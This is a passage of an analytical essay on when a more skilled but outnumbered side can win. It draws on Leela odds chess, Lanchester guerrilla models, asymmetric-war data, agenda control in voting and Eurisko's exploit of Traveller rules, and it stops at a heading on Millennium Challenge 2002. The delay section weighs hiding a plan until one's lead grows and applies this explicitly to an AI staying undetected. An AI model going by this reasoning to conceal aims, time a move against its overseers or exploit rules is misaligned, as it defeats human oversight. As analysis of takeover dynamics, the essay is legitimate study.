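| January 2025 | A knight | 60+30 | Joel Benjamin (2473) | 3.5–4.5 |
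| 2025 | A knight | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 14–2 |
| 2025 | A rook | 3+2 | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| February to December 2025 | A rook | Mostly 3+2 | Grandmasters in the world top 50 (average 2714) | 44.5–14.5 |
| November 2025 | A rook | 90+30 | 17 players (average 2166) | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | A queen (Xiong a knight) | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 |

Benjamin, a former US champion aged 60, was the only grandmaster in the table to play at a classical time limit. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, also reports that David Navara beat the ordinary version of Leela 7–3 at knight odds in 2024, in rapid and blitz. The odds-trained version then beat Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5 at those speeds. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* is the source for the details of Nakamura's matches, and it adds that Nakamura drew a bullet match (about a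 minute per player) at queen odds.

The most careful test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. It offered prize money for wins and draws, and the players were all in one room, which ruled out cheating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 classical games at rook odds, of which Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. This gives Leela a performance rating (the rating at which Elo's formula would have predicted its score) of 2321, though with so few games, anything from about 2220 to 2460 is plausible. Most of the rook-odds players were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings, in which case 2321 is too low. Leela was also playing up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card.

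The blitz performance rating of 2909 is based on 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters in the world's top 50. These games probably include Nakamura's match.

In March 2026 Kaufman, who runs the Leela odds accounts on his home computers, offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. International masters, grandmasters and one strong national master played more than 400 games at 3+1. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) names only Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, as finishing ahead, by 20 to 14. Ignoring draws, a player exactly equal to Leela at these odds would do at least that well about one time in five, so it is not certain that even Xiong is stronger.

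These results give a new estimate of the rating gap that an extra queen offsets. The Jerusalem report says that people need to be close to international master strength to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz. VnExpress puts Leela's rating at equal material above 3600, so the gap is now about 1,200 points, compared with 2,800 in titotal's games. The faster clock probably accounts for several hundred points of the drop. Most of the rest is presumably due to training and search, because on Kaufman's scale a stronger human should get more out of an extra queen than titotal did.

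The rating value of extra material seems steadier for masters with plenty of time. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in classical chess Leela would be an even match for a player rated about 2600 when giving knight odds, and about 2400 when giving rook odds. That makes a knight worth about 1,000 rating points and a rook about 1,200. An older list, quoted by a reader in Blass's thread *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat* (2025), gives 800 for a knight and 1,250 for a rook.

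Training is still improving play at odds, though. Kaufman, in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, reports that a network trained at rook odds played about 100 rating points better than the queen-odds network it replaced when giving odds such as two knights or two rooks. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (2025) reports that a larger network gained about another 50 points at queen odds against other programs. Any estimate of how much skill makes up for missing material therefore needs a date.

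### The clock as an arena

At rook odds, Leela's performance was 588 points higher in blitz than in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero attributes the difference to the time limit and rounds it to 600. Leela played at blitz speed in Jerusalem too, so only the humans had extra thinking time. Someone who could set the time limit anywhere in this range could change Leela's performance by about as much as the choice of arena changed the gap in the earlier ten-arena example, where it differed by 616 points depending on which side chose.

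The estimate of 600 is probably somewhat too high, because the opponents differed as well as the time control. Leela accepts early draws by repetition when the opening has gone badly, and weaker players willingly take them, which lowers its performance rating against weak fields. Against the titled players in Jerusalem its performance rating was 2417, which reduces the difference to about 490. That is close to the usual estimate that people play 500 points better at classical speed than at blitz.

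Smaller changes to the clock have large effects too. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela did more than 100 points worse with one extra second a move, although most of the slower games came after the humans had practised on the faster ones. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, so the extra second gave them over a minute more in a three-minute game.

In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman guessed that Nakamura would be an even match for Leela at knight odds if they played at 10+5 instead of 3+2. A reader doubted that the slower speed could make Nakamura 338 points stronger, the gain needed to make up for a 14–2 defeat. Over sixty moves, 10+5 allows three times as much thinking time as 3+2, and 90+30 allows 24 times as much. If going from 3+2 to 90+30 is worth 600 points and each doubling of time adds the same amount, Nakamura should gain only about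 210 points at 10+5. Kaufman could still be right if the first few extra minutes help the most.

Giving the human most of the thinking time is also a handicap for the engine. In the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Jouni Uski objected that Benjamin had received about a hundred times as much thinking time as Leela, as well as a knight. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) made the opposite complaint, that blitz proves nothing because people make silly mistakes at that speed. Kaufman replied that he expected Leela's performance to be several hundred points lower at long time limits, and conceded that at full queen odds the human usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

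### Trading pieces

People who beat these programs usually do it by trading pieces. In titotal's queen-odds games, he started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, or 30 per cent more. Once the knights and bishops had been traded, he had 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more, and without the rooks it would have been 17 against 8. If we treat material as spending in the Tullock function, his share of the prize rises from 57 per cent to 60 and then 68, although his lead stays at nine points.

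Each trade also leaves the more skilled side with fewer pieces to use its skill on. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games from the Lichess account where Leela plays without two or more pieces, had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life. He beat Leela after about nine attempts when it played without its knights and bishops. By the end, Leela had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger before he played. In the previous section's terms, he had moved the game towards positions where the gap in skill was smaller, but trading is part of chess, so this counts as playing well rather than choosing the game.

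Stronger players did the same in Jerusalem. Leela complicated the positions, and the five humans who won simplified them into winning endgames. They still had to play extremely well. Every winner scored at least 97 per cent for accuracy on Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves with an engine's, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

Leela naturally counters this method by avoiding trades. In the queen-for-knight games it often played for a closed position, with the pawns locked together, where the human could not easily make progress without giving back material. But Benjamin won his first two games against Leela by using closed positions, so locking the pawns does not always favour the same side.

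### How far to trust the online games

By December 2025 the Leela accounts had played more than a million games on Lichess, but the size of the sample doesn't correct for bias in how it was collected. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop, or switch to harder odds, once they start winning consistently, while those who are losing keep going. Leela's quick replies may also lead opponents to hurry. A commenter adds that people resign early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. All of this makes Leela look stronger than it is, and the analysis includes a guess that its estimates are a couple of hundred points too high. A spike in one chart came from a single user who had played more than a thousand games.

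Practice helps the humans. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and said that his many bullet games against Leela at queen odds had helped. Another strong player needed about 70 games at queen odds to get his score above half. Blass, who organized the Jerusalem event, expects any top player who scores 50 per cent against an engine at some handicap to do better in a rematch. Leela does not yet adapt to individual opponents, though *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that it could do so by studying their past games.

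titotal's experiment had the opposite problems: one player, a few dozen games and a program that made no allowance for his weaknesses. Someone of his strength would now probably lose most games to Leela at queen odds. Part of his argument holds up, since a near-beginner can still beat Leela when enough pieces are missing, and some positions may be beyond any amount of skill. But his games put the amount of material needed far too low. A forecaster who had taken the price of a queen from them would have badly understated the abler side's chances two years later.

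All of these games were played under the fixed rules of chess. Leela could not add pieces, take control of an opposing rook or postpone the game until the other player was tired. The humans could not bring in a second army, and nobody could replace checkmate as the goal. Most of the available choices belonged to the human challengers, who had more material but less skill than Leela. They picked the handicap and time control from a menu and stopped playing when they liked.

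## Refusing, delaying or hiding from a fight

Elo's formula and the square law give a side's chance of winning if a fight takes place, if it takes place now, and if it takes place in the open. Leela had to accept all three conditions because it played whatever game its challengers picked. Armies can often refuse to fight, wait for a better time or hide. Most of the evidence again concerns small armies, which are not always the more capable side.

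### Hiding

In 1962 the American defence analyst Seymour Deitchman adapted Lanchester's equations to guerrilla war in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*. An exposed force of C soldiers faces a hidden force of G fighters. The fighters can see their targets, so the exposed force loses aG soldiers per unit of time, as in the square law. The soldiers can only shoot into the wood or crowd where the fighters are, and the chance that a shot hits a fighter rises with the number of fighters there, so the hidden force loses bCG fighters per unit of time.

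Dividing the first rate by the second gives a/(bC), the number of soldiers lost for each fighter lost. Adding up these losses over a fight to the finish shows that the hidden side wins if aG₀ is greater than (b/2)C₀², where G₀ and C₀ are the starting numbers of fighters and soldiers.

Suppose b = a/1000. In the version of the model in Kress's *Analytic Modeling of Insurgencies* (2014), this means the two sides have equally good weapons, but the fighters live among 1,000 people and the soldiers cannot tell which of them are fighters. For 200 soldiers, (b/2)C₀² is 20a, so 20 hidden fighters are an even match for them. In the open, the 200 soldiers would wipe out the same 20 fighters and lose about one man.

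The model squares the exposed side's numbers but not the hidden side's, so hiding helps small forces most. Matching 400 soldiers takes 80 fighters, or one for every five soldiers instead of one for every ten. If all 1,000 people were fighters, they would match only about 1,414 soldiers. Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, presents this limiting case, in which the exposed side can make up for its disadvantage with 41 per cent more soldiers or weapons twice as deadly. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021), in *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, explain that this disadvantage remains because the soldiers know where the fighters started but not which ones they have already hit. Most of the 20 fighters' advantage therefore comes from the 980 people around them.

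The two sides in this example are equally skilled, but hiding also changes how much skill matters. Doubling a force's effectiveness cuts the number of fighters it needs to match 200 soldiers from 200 to 141 in the open, and from 20 to 10 if it is hidden. If the more skilled side is hiding, a model of open battle understates its advantage because it leaves out both the cover and the greater effect of skill.

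The hidden side can also choose whom to attack. If the 200 soldiers go out in four patrols of 50, and the fighters ambush one patrol at a time, they lose 50²/2,000 = 1.25 fighters per patrol. They therefore lose 5 fighters in destroying all four patrols, instead of 20. Deitchman listed group size, weapons and countertactics among the things the exposed side could get right. He still thought it would be extremely difficult to manage without the large numerical superiority successful defenders had needed in recent wars.

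### What happens when the soldiers get information

The model breaks down most easily if the soldiers learn who the fighters are. In 2014, Kress and MacKay generalised it to assume that informants or sensors direct a share of the exposed side's fire at live fighters, while the rest still lands at random. The table applies their equation to the 20 fighters among 1,000 people.

| Share of the soldiers' fire that goes to live fighters | Soldiers that 20 hidden fighters can match |
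|---|---|
| 0% | 200 |
| 1% | 135 |
| 5% | 80 |
| 10% | 60 |
| 50% | 28 |
| 100% | 20 |

Even a little information greatly reduces the protection that hiding gives. If the soldiers can direct one shot in ten, 60 of them can do what previously took 200.

Kress notes that a small percentage improvement in killing power helps more than the same percentage improvement in information. But an army that directs only 1 per cent of its fire well could increase that share fiftyfold, and it would need weapons about 23 times as deadly to get the same benefit from firepower. So if the abler side is the exposed one, looking for its opponent is probably a better use of its skill than shooting.

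The model also assumes that the fighters can keep shooting without revealing their positions, which is unlikely for anyone firing a rifle. In *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements* (1968), Marvin Schaffer extended Deitchman's model to include supporting weapons and troop morale. He warned that such models could not predict the outcome of an insurgency, and thought they were more useful for checking whether casualty claims were believable.

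### Delay

Suppose two sides are equal today, so that Elo's formula gives each a 50 per cent chance. One of them is improving faster, and its lead will grow by 40 rating points a month. It can pick the date of the fight, but each month there is a 3 per cent risk that its opponent discovers the plan, and discovery means defeat. If it waits t months, its chance of winning is

0.97^t × 1/(1 + 10^(−40t/400)).

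The first factor is the hiding side's chance of staying undiscovered, and the second is its chance of then winning the fight. After eight months they are 78 and 86 per cent, and their product peaks at 68 per cent. After 23 months the product is back below 50 per cent, because by then the side has more likely than not been discovered.

| Monthly risk of discovery | Best time to wait | Chance of winning |
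|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 months | 84% |
| 3% | 8 months | 68% |
| 5% | 5 months | 59% |
| 10% | 1 month | 50.2% |

When the risk of discovery is 10 per cent, waiting gains almost nothing. One month raises the chance of winning the fight from 50 to 55.7 per cent, a relative increase of 11 per cent, but the risk of discovery cancels nearly all of it. Each further month adds less, because the chance of winning levels off as the lead grows.

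How long a side should wait depends heavily on the starting gap. At a 3 per cent risk, it should stop waiting once it leads by about 330 points, wherever it began. A side already 400 points ahead should therefore fight at once, while one 400 points behind should wait about 18 months, which raises its chance of winning from 9 to 50 per cent. Delay helps most when a side would lose today but is learning faster than its opponent. A side with a large lead has little reason to risk waiting.

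These figures depend heavily on how much discovery hurts the side that is hiding. If discovery only brought the fight forward, with whatever lead that side had built up by then, it could wait as long as it liked without harm. The figures also hold only if the opponent doesn't use the time to improve its own position. An opponent who suspects something may train harder or open new battlefields, and then the lead may not grow at all. For an AI, the calculation would depend on whether it could stay undetected.

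A lead can also grow because the opponent weakens. North Vietnam lost so heavily in the Tet Offensive of 1968 that it cut back operations and withdrew some troops the following year. Its leaders expected American public opinion to force President Nixon out of the war if they held on. The last American combat troops left in 1973. North Vietnam, the smaller side and the less effective one in open battle, gained more from those four years than it could have won on the battlefield in 1969.

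### Refusing battle

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) contains the best-known evidence on small sides that refuse the kind of fight their opponent wants. It covers wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was much more powerful than the other. Arreguín-Toft measured power as a state's population multiplied by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because large states have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which it was still at least five times its opponent's. For the United States against North Vietnam, excluding their allies, the ratio was about 49 to 1. This measures only size, so his "strong actor" is the larger side, which may not be the abler one.

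He then divided strategies into *direct* ones, which target the enemy's armed forces to destroy its capacity to fight, and *indirect* ones, which target its will to fight. The smaller side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, in which fighters inflict losses while avoiding pitched battles. The larger side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, usually by attacking civilians. He also counts bombing campaigns as barbarism if they continue after it is clear that they have no military effect.

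He predicted that the larger side would win if both sides used the same kind of strategy, because nothing would then get in the way of its superior power. If the strategies differed in kind, he expected a longer war that the smaller side would tend to win. The results support both predictions. The larger side won 76 per cent of same-strategy wars but only 36 per cent of the others, and wars lasted 4.9 years on average when the strategies differed, compared with 2.7 when they were the same.

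The appendix to his article lists every war, which makes it possible to split the results by the year in which each war began.

| Wars won by the larger side | Same kind of strategy | Opposite kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Began before 1950 | 94 of 117 (80%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Began in 1950 or later | 18 of 30 (60%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| All | 112 of 147 (76%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

In both periods, the larger side did worse when the two sides used opposite strategies, so the pattern isn't just due to guerrilla wars becoming more common after 1950. But the larger side's record also got worse from the first period to the second when both sides used the same kind of strategy, so the spread of guerrilla warfare, which is Arreguín-Toft's explanation for the rise in upsets, can't be the whole explanation.

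### How much the war data can prove

The 36 per cent figure comes from only 22 wars. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 20 and 57 per cent. Another 27 wars on the list have no code for strategy, because historians of colonial and civil wars often did not record how each side fought.

Armies do not choose their strategies at random. Arreguín-Toft says that guerrillas need a sanctuary, such as mountains or a friendly border, and a population that supports them. Both would help a small army whatever strategy it chose. He checked one alternative explanation, outside help short of troops. Small sides without such help were still three times as likely to win when their strategy was the opposite of their opponent's as when it was similar.

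Coding is a more awkward problem, because in 39 of the wars at least one side changed strategy or used several at once, and Arreguín-Toft had to reduce each of these wars to a single code. In Vietnam he found four combinations of strategies. The United States lost the two in which the sides used opposite kinds of strategy (its bombing of the North and its search-and-destroy missions against guerrillas) and won the two in which they used the same kind (the battles between regular units and the campaign against the guerrillas' leaders and villages). In a footnote, he says he coded the war as opposite on balance, but the appendix lists it as the same. Correcting one war hardly changes the percentages, but the discrepancy shows how much the coding depends on judgement.

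Several of the most famous guerrilla victories also count against the theory. The appendix codes the French wars in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as same-strategy wars that the larger side lost. Arreguín-Toft nevertheless used the theory in his later book, *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), to explain why the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan after a decade while the United States won there in a few months in 2002. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, so whether the United States won depends on the end date chosen.

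The wars that small sides won in open battle may be the most informative about skill. Britain and France beat China in the Second Opium War, Japan beat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and Israel beat its neighbours in six days in 1967. The appendix lists all four as defeats of the larger side in same-strategy wars. The winners had better weapons, training or organisation, and they sought battle instead of avoiding it. A count of people and soldiers badly understated their chances because it left out how well they fought, and they did not need to leave the fixed contest to win. A small side that is much more skilled may do better to accept a battle it can win quickly than to refuse it.

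### Unequal resolve

Andrew Mack had proposed a different explanation in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). As Arreguín-Toft sets it out, a large state fighting a small one has less interest in winning because it is in no danger of being destroyed, while the small side is fighting to survive. When the war goes badly, voters or rival politicians in the large state lose patience and force its leaders to give up, even if the army could have continued. The small side wins because it cares more, and its strategy is secondary.

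Arreguín-Toft raises three objections to Mack's theory. First, large states often care about small wars. Britain fought the Boer republics because it believed that control of the Cape protected the route to India, and American leaders thought their credibility was at stake in Vietnam. Second, the theory doesn't explain why some of these wars end in weeks, before anyone can lose patience. Third, if a difference in power always produced the same difference in resolve, small sides should not have started winning more often.

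The third objection is weaker than it looks, because resolve can change while power stays the same. Butler (2009), in a doctoral dissertation, reports that foreign powers won 86 per cent of their counterinsurgency campaigns between 1816 and 1945 but only 29 per cent between 1945 and 1997, often in the same territories. He attributes the change to the Second World War, when colonised peoples saw the European powers defeated and concluded that those powers could be challenged. This would also help explain why the larger side's record declined even when both sides used the same kind of strategy.

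Resolve may be part of what Arreguín-Toft measured. A government willing to burn villages to defeat guerrillas probably wants badly to win. If it wins, he counts this as a success for matching an indirect strategy with an indirect one, but its determination may have mattered just as much.

The two explanations can also work together. Arreguín-Toft accepts that impatience at home drove the United States out of Vietnam, but argues that it could do so only because the war took so long. Atkinson and colleagues offer a way to quantify this by letting one side withdraw once its losses reach a certain level. In the earlier example, the 200 soldiers could have weapons as good as their enemy's and leave after losing 20 men.

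| Fighters needed to match 200 soldiers | Soldiers fight to the last man | Soldiers leave after losing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters in the open | 200 | 87 |
| Fighters hidden among 1,000 people | 20 | 4 |

Low resolve alone reduces the number of fighters needed by more than half. Hiding alone reduces it by nine-tenths, and the two together reduce it by 98 per cent. The 98 per cent figure depends on the soldiers' leaders being willing to quit after 20 deaths, which guerrillas can't know in advance.

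Atkinson and colleagues describe a tank battle in Lebanon in 1982 that went much the same way on a smaller scale. An Israeli battalion of 30 tanks was driving in single file towards the village of Ein-A-Tinna, which it believed to be empty. About six Syrian tanks hit the first Israeli tank as it came round a bend, then the second, then the third. Only one Israeli tank at a time could fire, and the battalion commander retreated to regroup. By Kress's equations for this kind of fight, a column with equally good tanks would lose 18 in destroying all six defenders. On those figures the Israelis had enough tanks to win, but they would have lost far more than their commander was willing to lose for a village.

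### Surviving and winning

The war data suggest that refusing to fight protects a small side more reliably than it brings victory. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the larger side. Among the 14 wars he counted as wins for a smaller side that used the opposite strategy to its opponent's is the Tamil rebellion of 1983 to 1990. The rebels survived, but they never got a state, and the Sri Lankan army destroyed them in 2009.

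Kress reaches a similar conclusion from a version of the guerrilla model in which stray fire kills civilians and drives their relatives to join the insurgents. If the government knew exactly whom to shoot, it would end the insurgency almost immediately. Under what he calls reasonable assumptions, a government with imperfect information can never eliminate the insurgents and can at best hold their numbers at a manageable level. He gave Afghanistan and Syria as examples in 2014. Insurgents have since taken both capitals, Kabul in 2021 and Damascus in 2024. The model allows for this, because in one form of containment the government fights at low intensity and a small shift in the balance can bring it down. Insurgents who survive can therefore win, but they may wait years for an opportunity they do not control.

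Avoiding battle keeps guerrillas alive only under certain conditions. They cannot defend their farms, towns or families, so they leave them in the enemy's hands and rely on its restraint. After the British took Bloemfontein in 1900, the Boer commanders were almost evenly divided on whether to fight on, and their trust in British decency persuaded them to continue. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps, more than all the soldiers killed on both sides, and the Boers lost the war. In the Caucasus, Chechen fighters held off the Russian army from their forests and mountain forts for decades. The Russians eventually cut down the forests, brought up their heavy artillery, and broke the resistance by 1859.

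Some sides have too much to lose to refuse a fight. After its defeat at Sedan in 1870, France considered a guerrilla war and had the territory and population for one, but it surrendered because the Prussians were threatening Paris. A more capable side can hide while it grows stronger, but it eventually has to come out and fight if it wants a city, a market or anything else that stays in one place. North Vietnam survived the Americans by avoiding battle when it was going badly, then captured Saigon in 1975 with tanks and regular divisions.

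## Changing the rules or what counts as winning

North Vietnam could go on avoiding battle because it only had to stay in the war, while the United States had to keep South Vietnam secure for as long as the war lasted. Force ratios and ratings cannot represent this difference in winning conditions.

A side can get around the rules in three ways. It *exploits* them by doing something they allow but the rule-makers did not expect. It *amends* them by persuading or outvoting whoever has the authority to change them. It *acts outside* them by doing something they forbid or do not cover, such as altering the scoreboard. An exploit works until somebody closes the loophole, and an amendment works because it is now the rule. A win from outside the rules lasts only while nobody notices it or nobody can reverse it.

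### A defender who must hold every front

Suppose a defender has 20 fronts, holds each with probability 0.95, and loses the war if a single front falls. If the fronts are independent, the defender holds all of them with probability 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. If they all hold or all fall together, perhaps because one cipher protects them all, the probability is 95 per cent.

The table also gives an intermediate case, where half of each front's 5 per cent risk comes from a disaster in which every front is lost at once.

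| Fronts | Independent | Half the risk shared | Stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 86% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 58% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 27% | 95% |

A 95 per cent score corresponds to a lead of about 510 points in Elo's formula. To have a 95 per cent chance of holding all of 20 independent fronts, the defender would have to win each with probability 0.9974, which takes a lead of about 1,040 points. The change in winning condition therefore roughly doubles the lead the defender needs.

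Redundancy is an easier remedy than skill. If the defender puts a second, independent line behind each front, a front falls only when both lines fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The defender then holds all 20 fronts 95 per cent of the time. In practice, whatever breaks the first line often breaks the second too, so 95 per cent is an upper limit.

These calculations take the effort on each front as given. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, let both sides choose their effort. Each front is a Tullock contest, so a side's chance of winning it equals its share of the total effort there. Let D be what the defender gains by holding every front, A what the attacker gains by taking at least one, and n the number of fronts. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in the survey *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, give the solution when D is at least (n − 1) times A. Both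 sides spread their effort evenly, and the defender exerts D/A times as much as the attacker on every front. The defender therefore wins each front with probability D/(A + D), and all n fronts with probability (D/(A + D))ⁿ.

With 20 fronts, D = 19 and A = 1, this reproduces the example. The defender cares 19 times as much as the attacker and outspends it 19 to 1 on every front, but still loses the war 64 per cent of the time. It spends 6.8 in total, which equals its expected winnings (36 per cent of 19), so on average it gains nothing by defending. The attacker spends 0.36 and gains 0.28 on average. Mack's argument that the side with more at stake tends to win doesn't hold here, because the defender's higher stake cannot make up for having to win on all 20 fronts when the attacker needs only one.

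With the same stakes but more than 20 fronts, the defender sometimes gives up without committing any resources. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) gives the formula for how often this happens. With 40 fronts, the defender fights 49 per cent of the time and holds every front in 36 per cent of those fights, so it keeps the network safe about 18 per cent of the time. Clark and Konrad found that even an advantage on every front does not help the defender if there are enough fronts.

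Kovenock and colleagues also tested the theory on 96 students at Purdue University, who attacked or defended four targets for money. In half of the rounds, whoever spent more on a target was certain to win it. The theory predicts that attackers will then pick one target at random, and more than 80 per cent of the time they attacked at most one. In the other rounds, spending more only improved the chance of winning. The theory predicts that attackers will then spread their money evenly, but they spent something on every target less than 30 per cent of the time and attacked a single one almost 45 per cent of the time. Both sides also spent more than the theory predicts. People seem to understand the advantage of needing only one success more easily than how best to use it.

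If the 0.95 comes from skill, a more skilled defender who has to hold every front will do much worse than a single-front model suggests, while a more skilled attacker who needs only one success will do much better. Even a 5 per cent chance on each of 20 fronts gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. The more skilled side would therefore prefer to attack, or to define success so that one win is enough. Often it can't, because anyone who owns a power grid or governs a city has to protect all of it.

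### Amending the rules by controlling the agenda

Changing the rules usually takes a vote, and whoever decides what people vote on can have far more influence than their single vote suggests. Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara have £99 to divide and start with £33 each. Only Anna can propose a new division. All three then vote between each proposal and the current division, choosing whichever gives them more, and the majority wins.

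| Step | Anna | Ben | Cara | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £33 | £33 | £33 | |
| First proposal | £40 | £59 | £0 | Anna and Ben |
| Second proposal | £98 | £0 | £1 | Anna and Cara |

After two votes, Anna has £98. If she then proposed to keep nothing, give Ben £1 and Cara £2, and throw the rest away, Ben and Cara would vote for that too. Each vote would have made two of the three better off, yet all three would end up poorer than they started.

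Anna's method works because majority preferences can be circular even when each voter's preferences are consistent. The lecture slides *Multidimensional Spatial Voting* give the simplest case, in which there are three voters and three options, and majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Whichever option enters the voting last wins, so a chair who sets the order can make any of the three win.

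McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, modelled each policy as a point in a space with two or more dimensions, such as tax and defence spending, with each voter preferring points closer to his or her own ideal. Almost always, no policy can survive a vote against every other, and then a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other, even to one that leaves everyone worse off, like the £3 above. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any smoothly varying preferences. The theorem applies only when there is more than one issue. If the committee decides only a tax rate, and each member prefers rates nearer to his or her favourite, the middle member's favourite beats every alternative, so no chain leads away from it.

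The theorem concerns what someone who controls the agenda can do. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* makes this point to correct some readers' belief that the theorem shows majority votes produce random outcomes. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list the conditions the agenda setter needs. The setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to choose the order and number of proposals. Members must vote sincerely, meaning for whichever option they prefer in the current vote, and must switch for tiny gains, as Cara did for £1.

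Anna's plan fails if her colleagues look one vote ahead. If she has to announce both proposals in advance, Ben can see that he would not keep his £59 after the second vote, so he joins Cara in rejecting the first proposal. The second proposal also loses to the equal division, and Anna ends with £33.

The order of voting matters almost as much. British and American parliamentary practice normally puts the existing arrangement into the final vote. Anna's proposal must then beat the existing split of £33 each, so the best she can do in whole pounds is to give one colleague £34 and keep £65.

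Feld and colleagues also measured how hard it is to move the outcome away from the centre. They draw every line that has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and then the smallest circle that touches all of them. McKelvey had earlier named this circle the *yolk*. It shrinks as the voters' ideals come closer to having a natural middle. The geometry implies that one vote can take the outcome at most twice the yolk's radius further from its centre. If the radius is 1 and the setter's ideal is 50 away, it takes at least 25 votes to get there from the centre. Feld and colleagues show that such paths tend to swing wildly back and forth, which members would probably notice.

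A model that counts votes would predict that Anna gets a third of the money, but she can get more because she is skilled and controls the agenda. A less skilled chair who proposed £98 for herself straight away would lose, and a skilled member who saw the whole path but did not control the agenda would gain nothing. Anna's result also depends on her colleagues' skill, since a little foresight on their part would take away everything she gained. A more skilled side that controls the agenda should do best against opponents who do not look ahead, or who cannot because it reveals one proposal at a time.

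### Exploiting the rules: Eurisko

In July 1981 Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford, entered a tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller in San Mateo, California. Each player designed a fleet on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. Lenat had never played before. Eurisko, a program he had written, did much of the designing. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) draws partly on an interview with Lenat.

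Lenat gave the program descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, such as armour, agility and types of gun. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and used the results to adjust a score for each concept's worth. It cut the score for energy guns from 500 to 100 after finding how cheaply armour could stop them. After some 10,000 simulated battles it had settled on a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Most rivals brought about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. In the first battle the opponent destroyed 50 of Lenat's ships and lost 19 of its own 20. Most later opponents surrendered within minutes.

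The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship so agile that no ordinary enemy ship could hit it. Eurisko found this design after a lifeboat survived many rounds of a simulated battle after everything else had sunk. A player who has to destroy the whole enemy fleet cannot win if one of its ships is impossible to hit. Eurisko also designed a ship solely to destroy opponents' lifeboats.

In Malcolm Gladwell's 2009 retelling, Lenat remembered the winning fleet as a vast number of small, defenceless ships that sat still and sank when hit. *How David Beats Goliath*, a post about game design, quotes Gladwell's figure of a thousand such ships. The fleet list reproduced in *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post, contradicts this. It has 75 armoured missile ships of 11,100 tons each, 11 larger support ships, and 10 small craft carried inside other ships. The 75 missile ships used hollowed-out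 asteroids as hulls to save money. At list price the fleet costs about 1.23 trillion credits, well over budget. A 20 per cent discount on each copy of a design after the first would bring the total within budget, at 998 billion. If that was the rule, it favoured fleets of identical ships.

Other parts of the legend are also overstated. Johnson describes the event as a national championship, but *Note to Self* found three separate tournaments in 1981, with three winners and no play-off. At San Mateo the runner-up had independently brought a similar fleet of many fairly small, armoured ships, so a person could find the main weakness in the rules without Eurisko. Lenat credited himself with 60 per cent of the win and the program with 40 per cent. He had guided the search each morning, encouraging good ideas and removing errors.

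The organisers responded by changing the rules for 1982 and holding back the final version until about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would have been too short for the program in its first year, but the general principles it had learned carried over, and he won again. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he stayed away.

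The details of the second win are much less certain. Neither *Note to Self* nor petedavies, a member of a Traveller forum who has collected the surviving documents, could find the 1982 fleet. The most quoted detail, that Eurisko sank its own damaged ships to keep the rest of the fleet agile, rests on Lenat's memory nearly three decades later. The second edition of the ship-design rules came out in 1980, as petedavies points out, so the publisher could not have written it in response to the 1981 result, despite what some fans believe.

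Lenat thought the other players had filled gaps in the rules with realistic assumptions about war, while Eurisko knew too little about the world to do so. In effect, his rivals also followed a set of customary rules, while Lenat followed only the printed ones and played well by them. A forecast based on experience of Traveller, or on how conventional fleets fared against each other, would have badly understated his chances.

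### Changing the rules after the result: Millennium Challenge 2002

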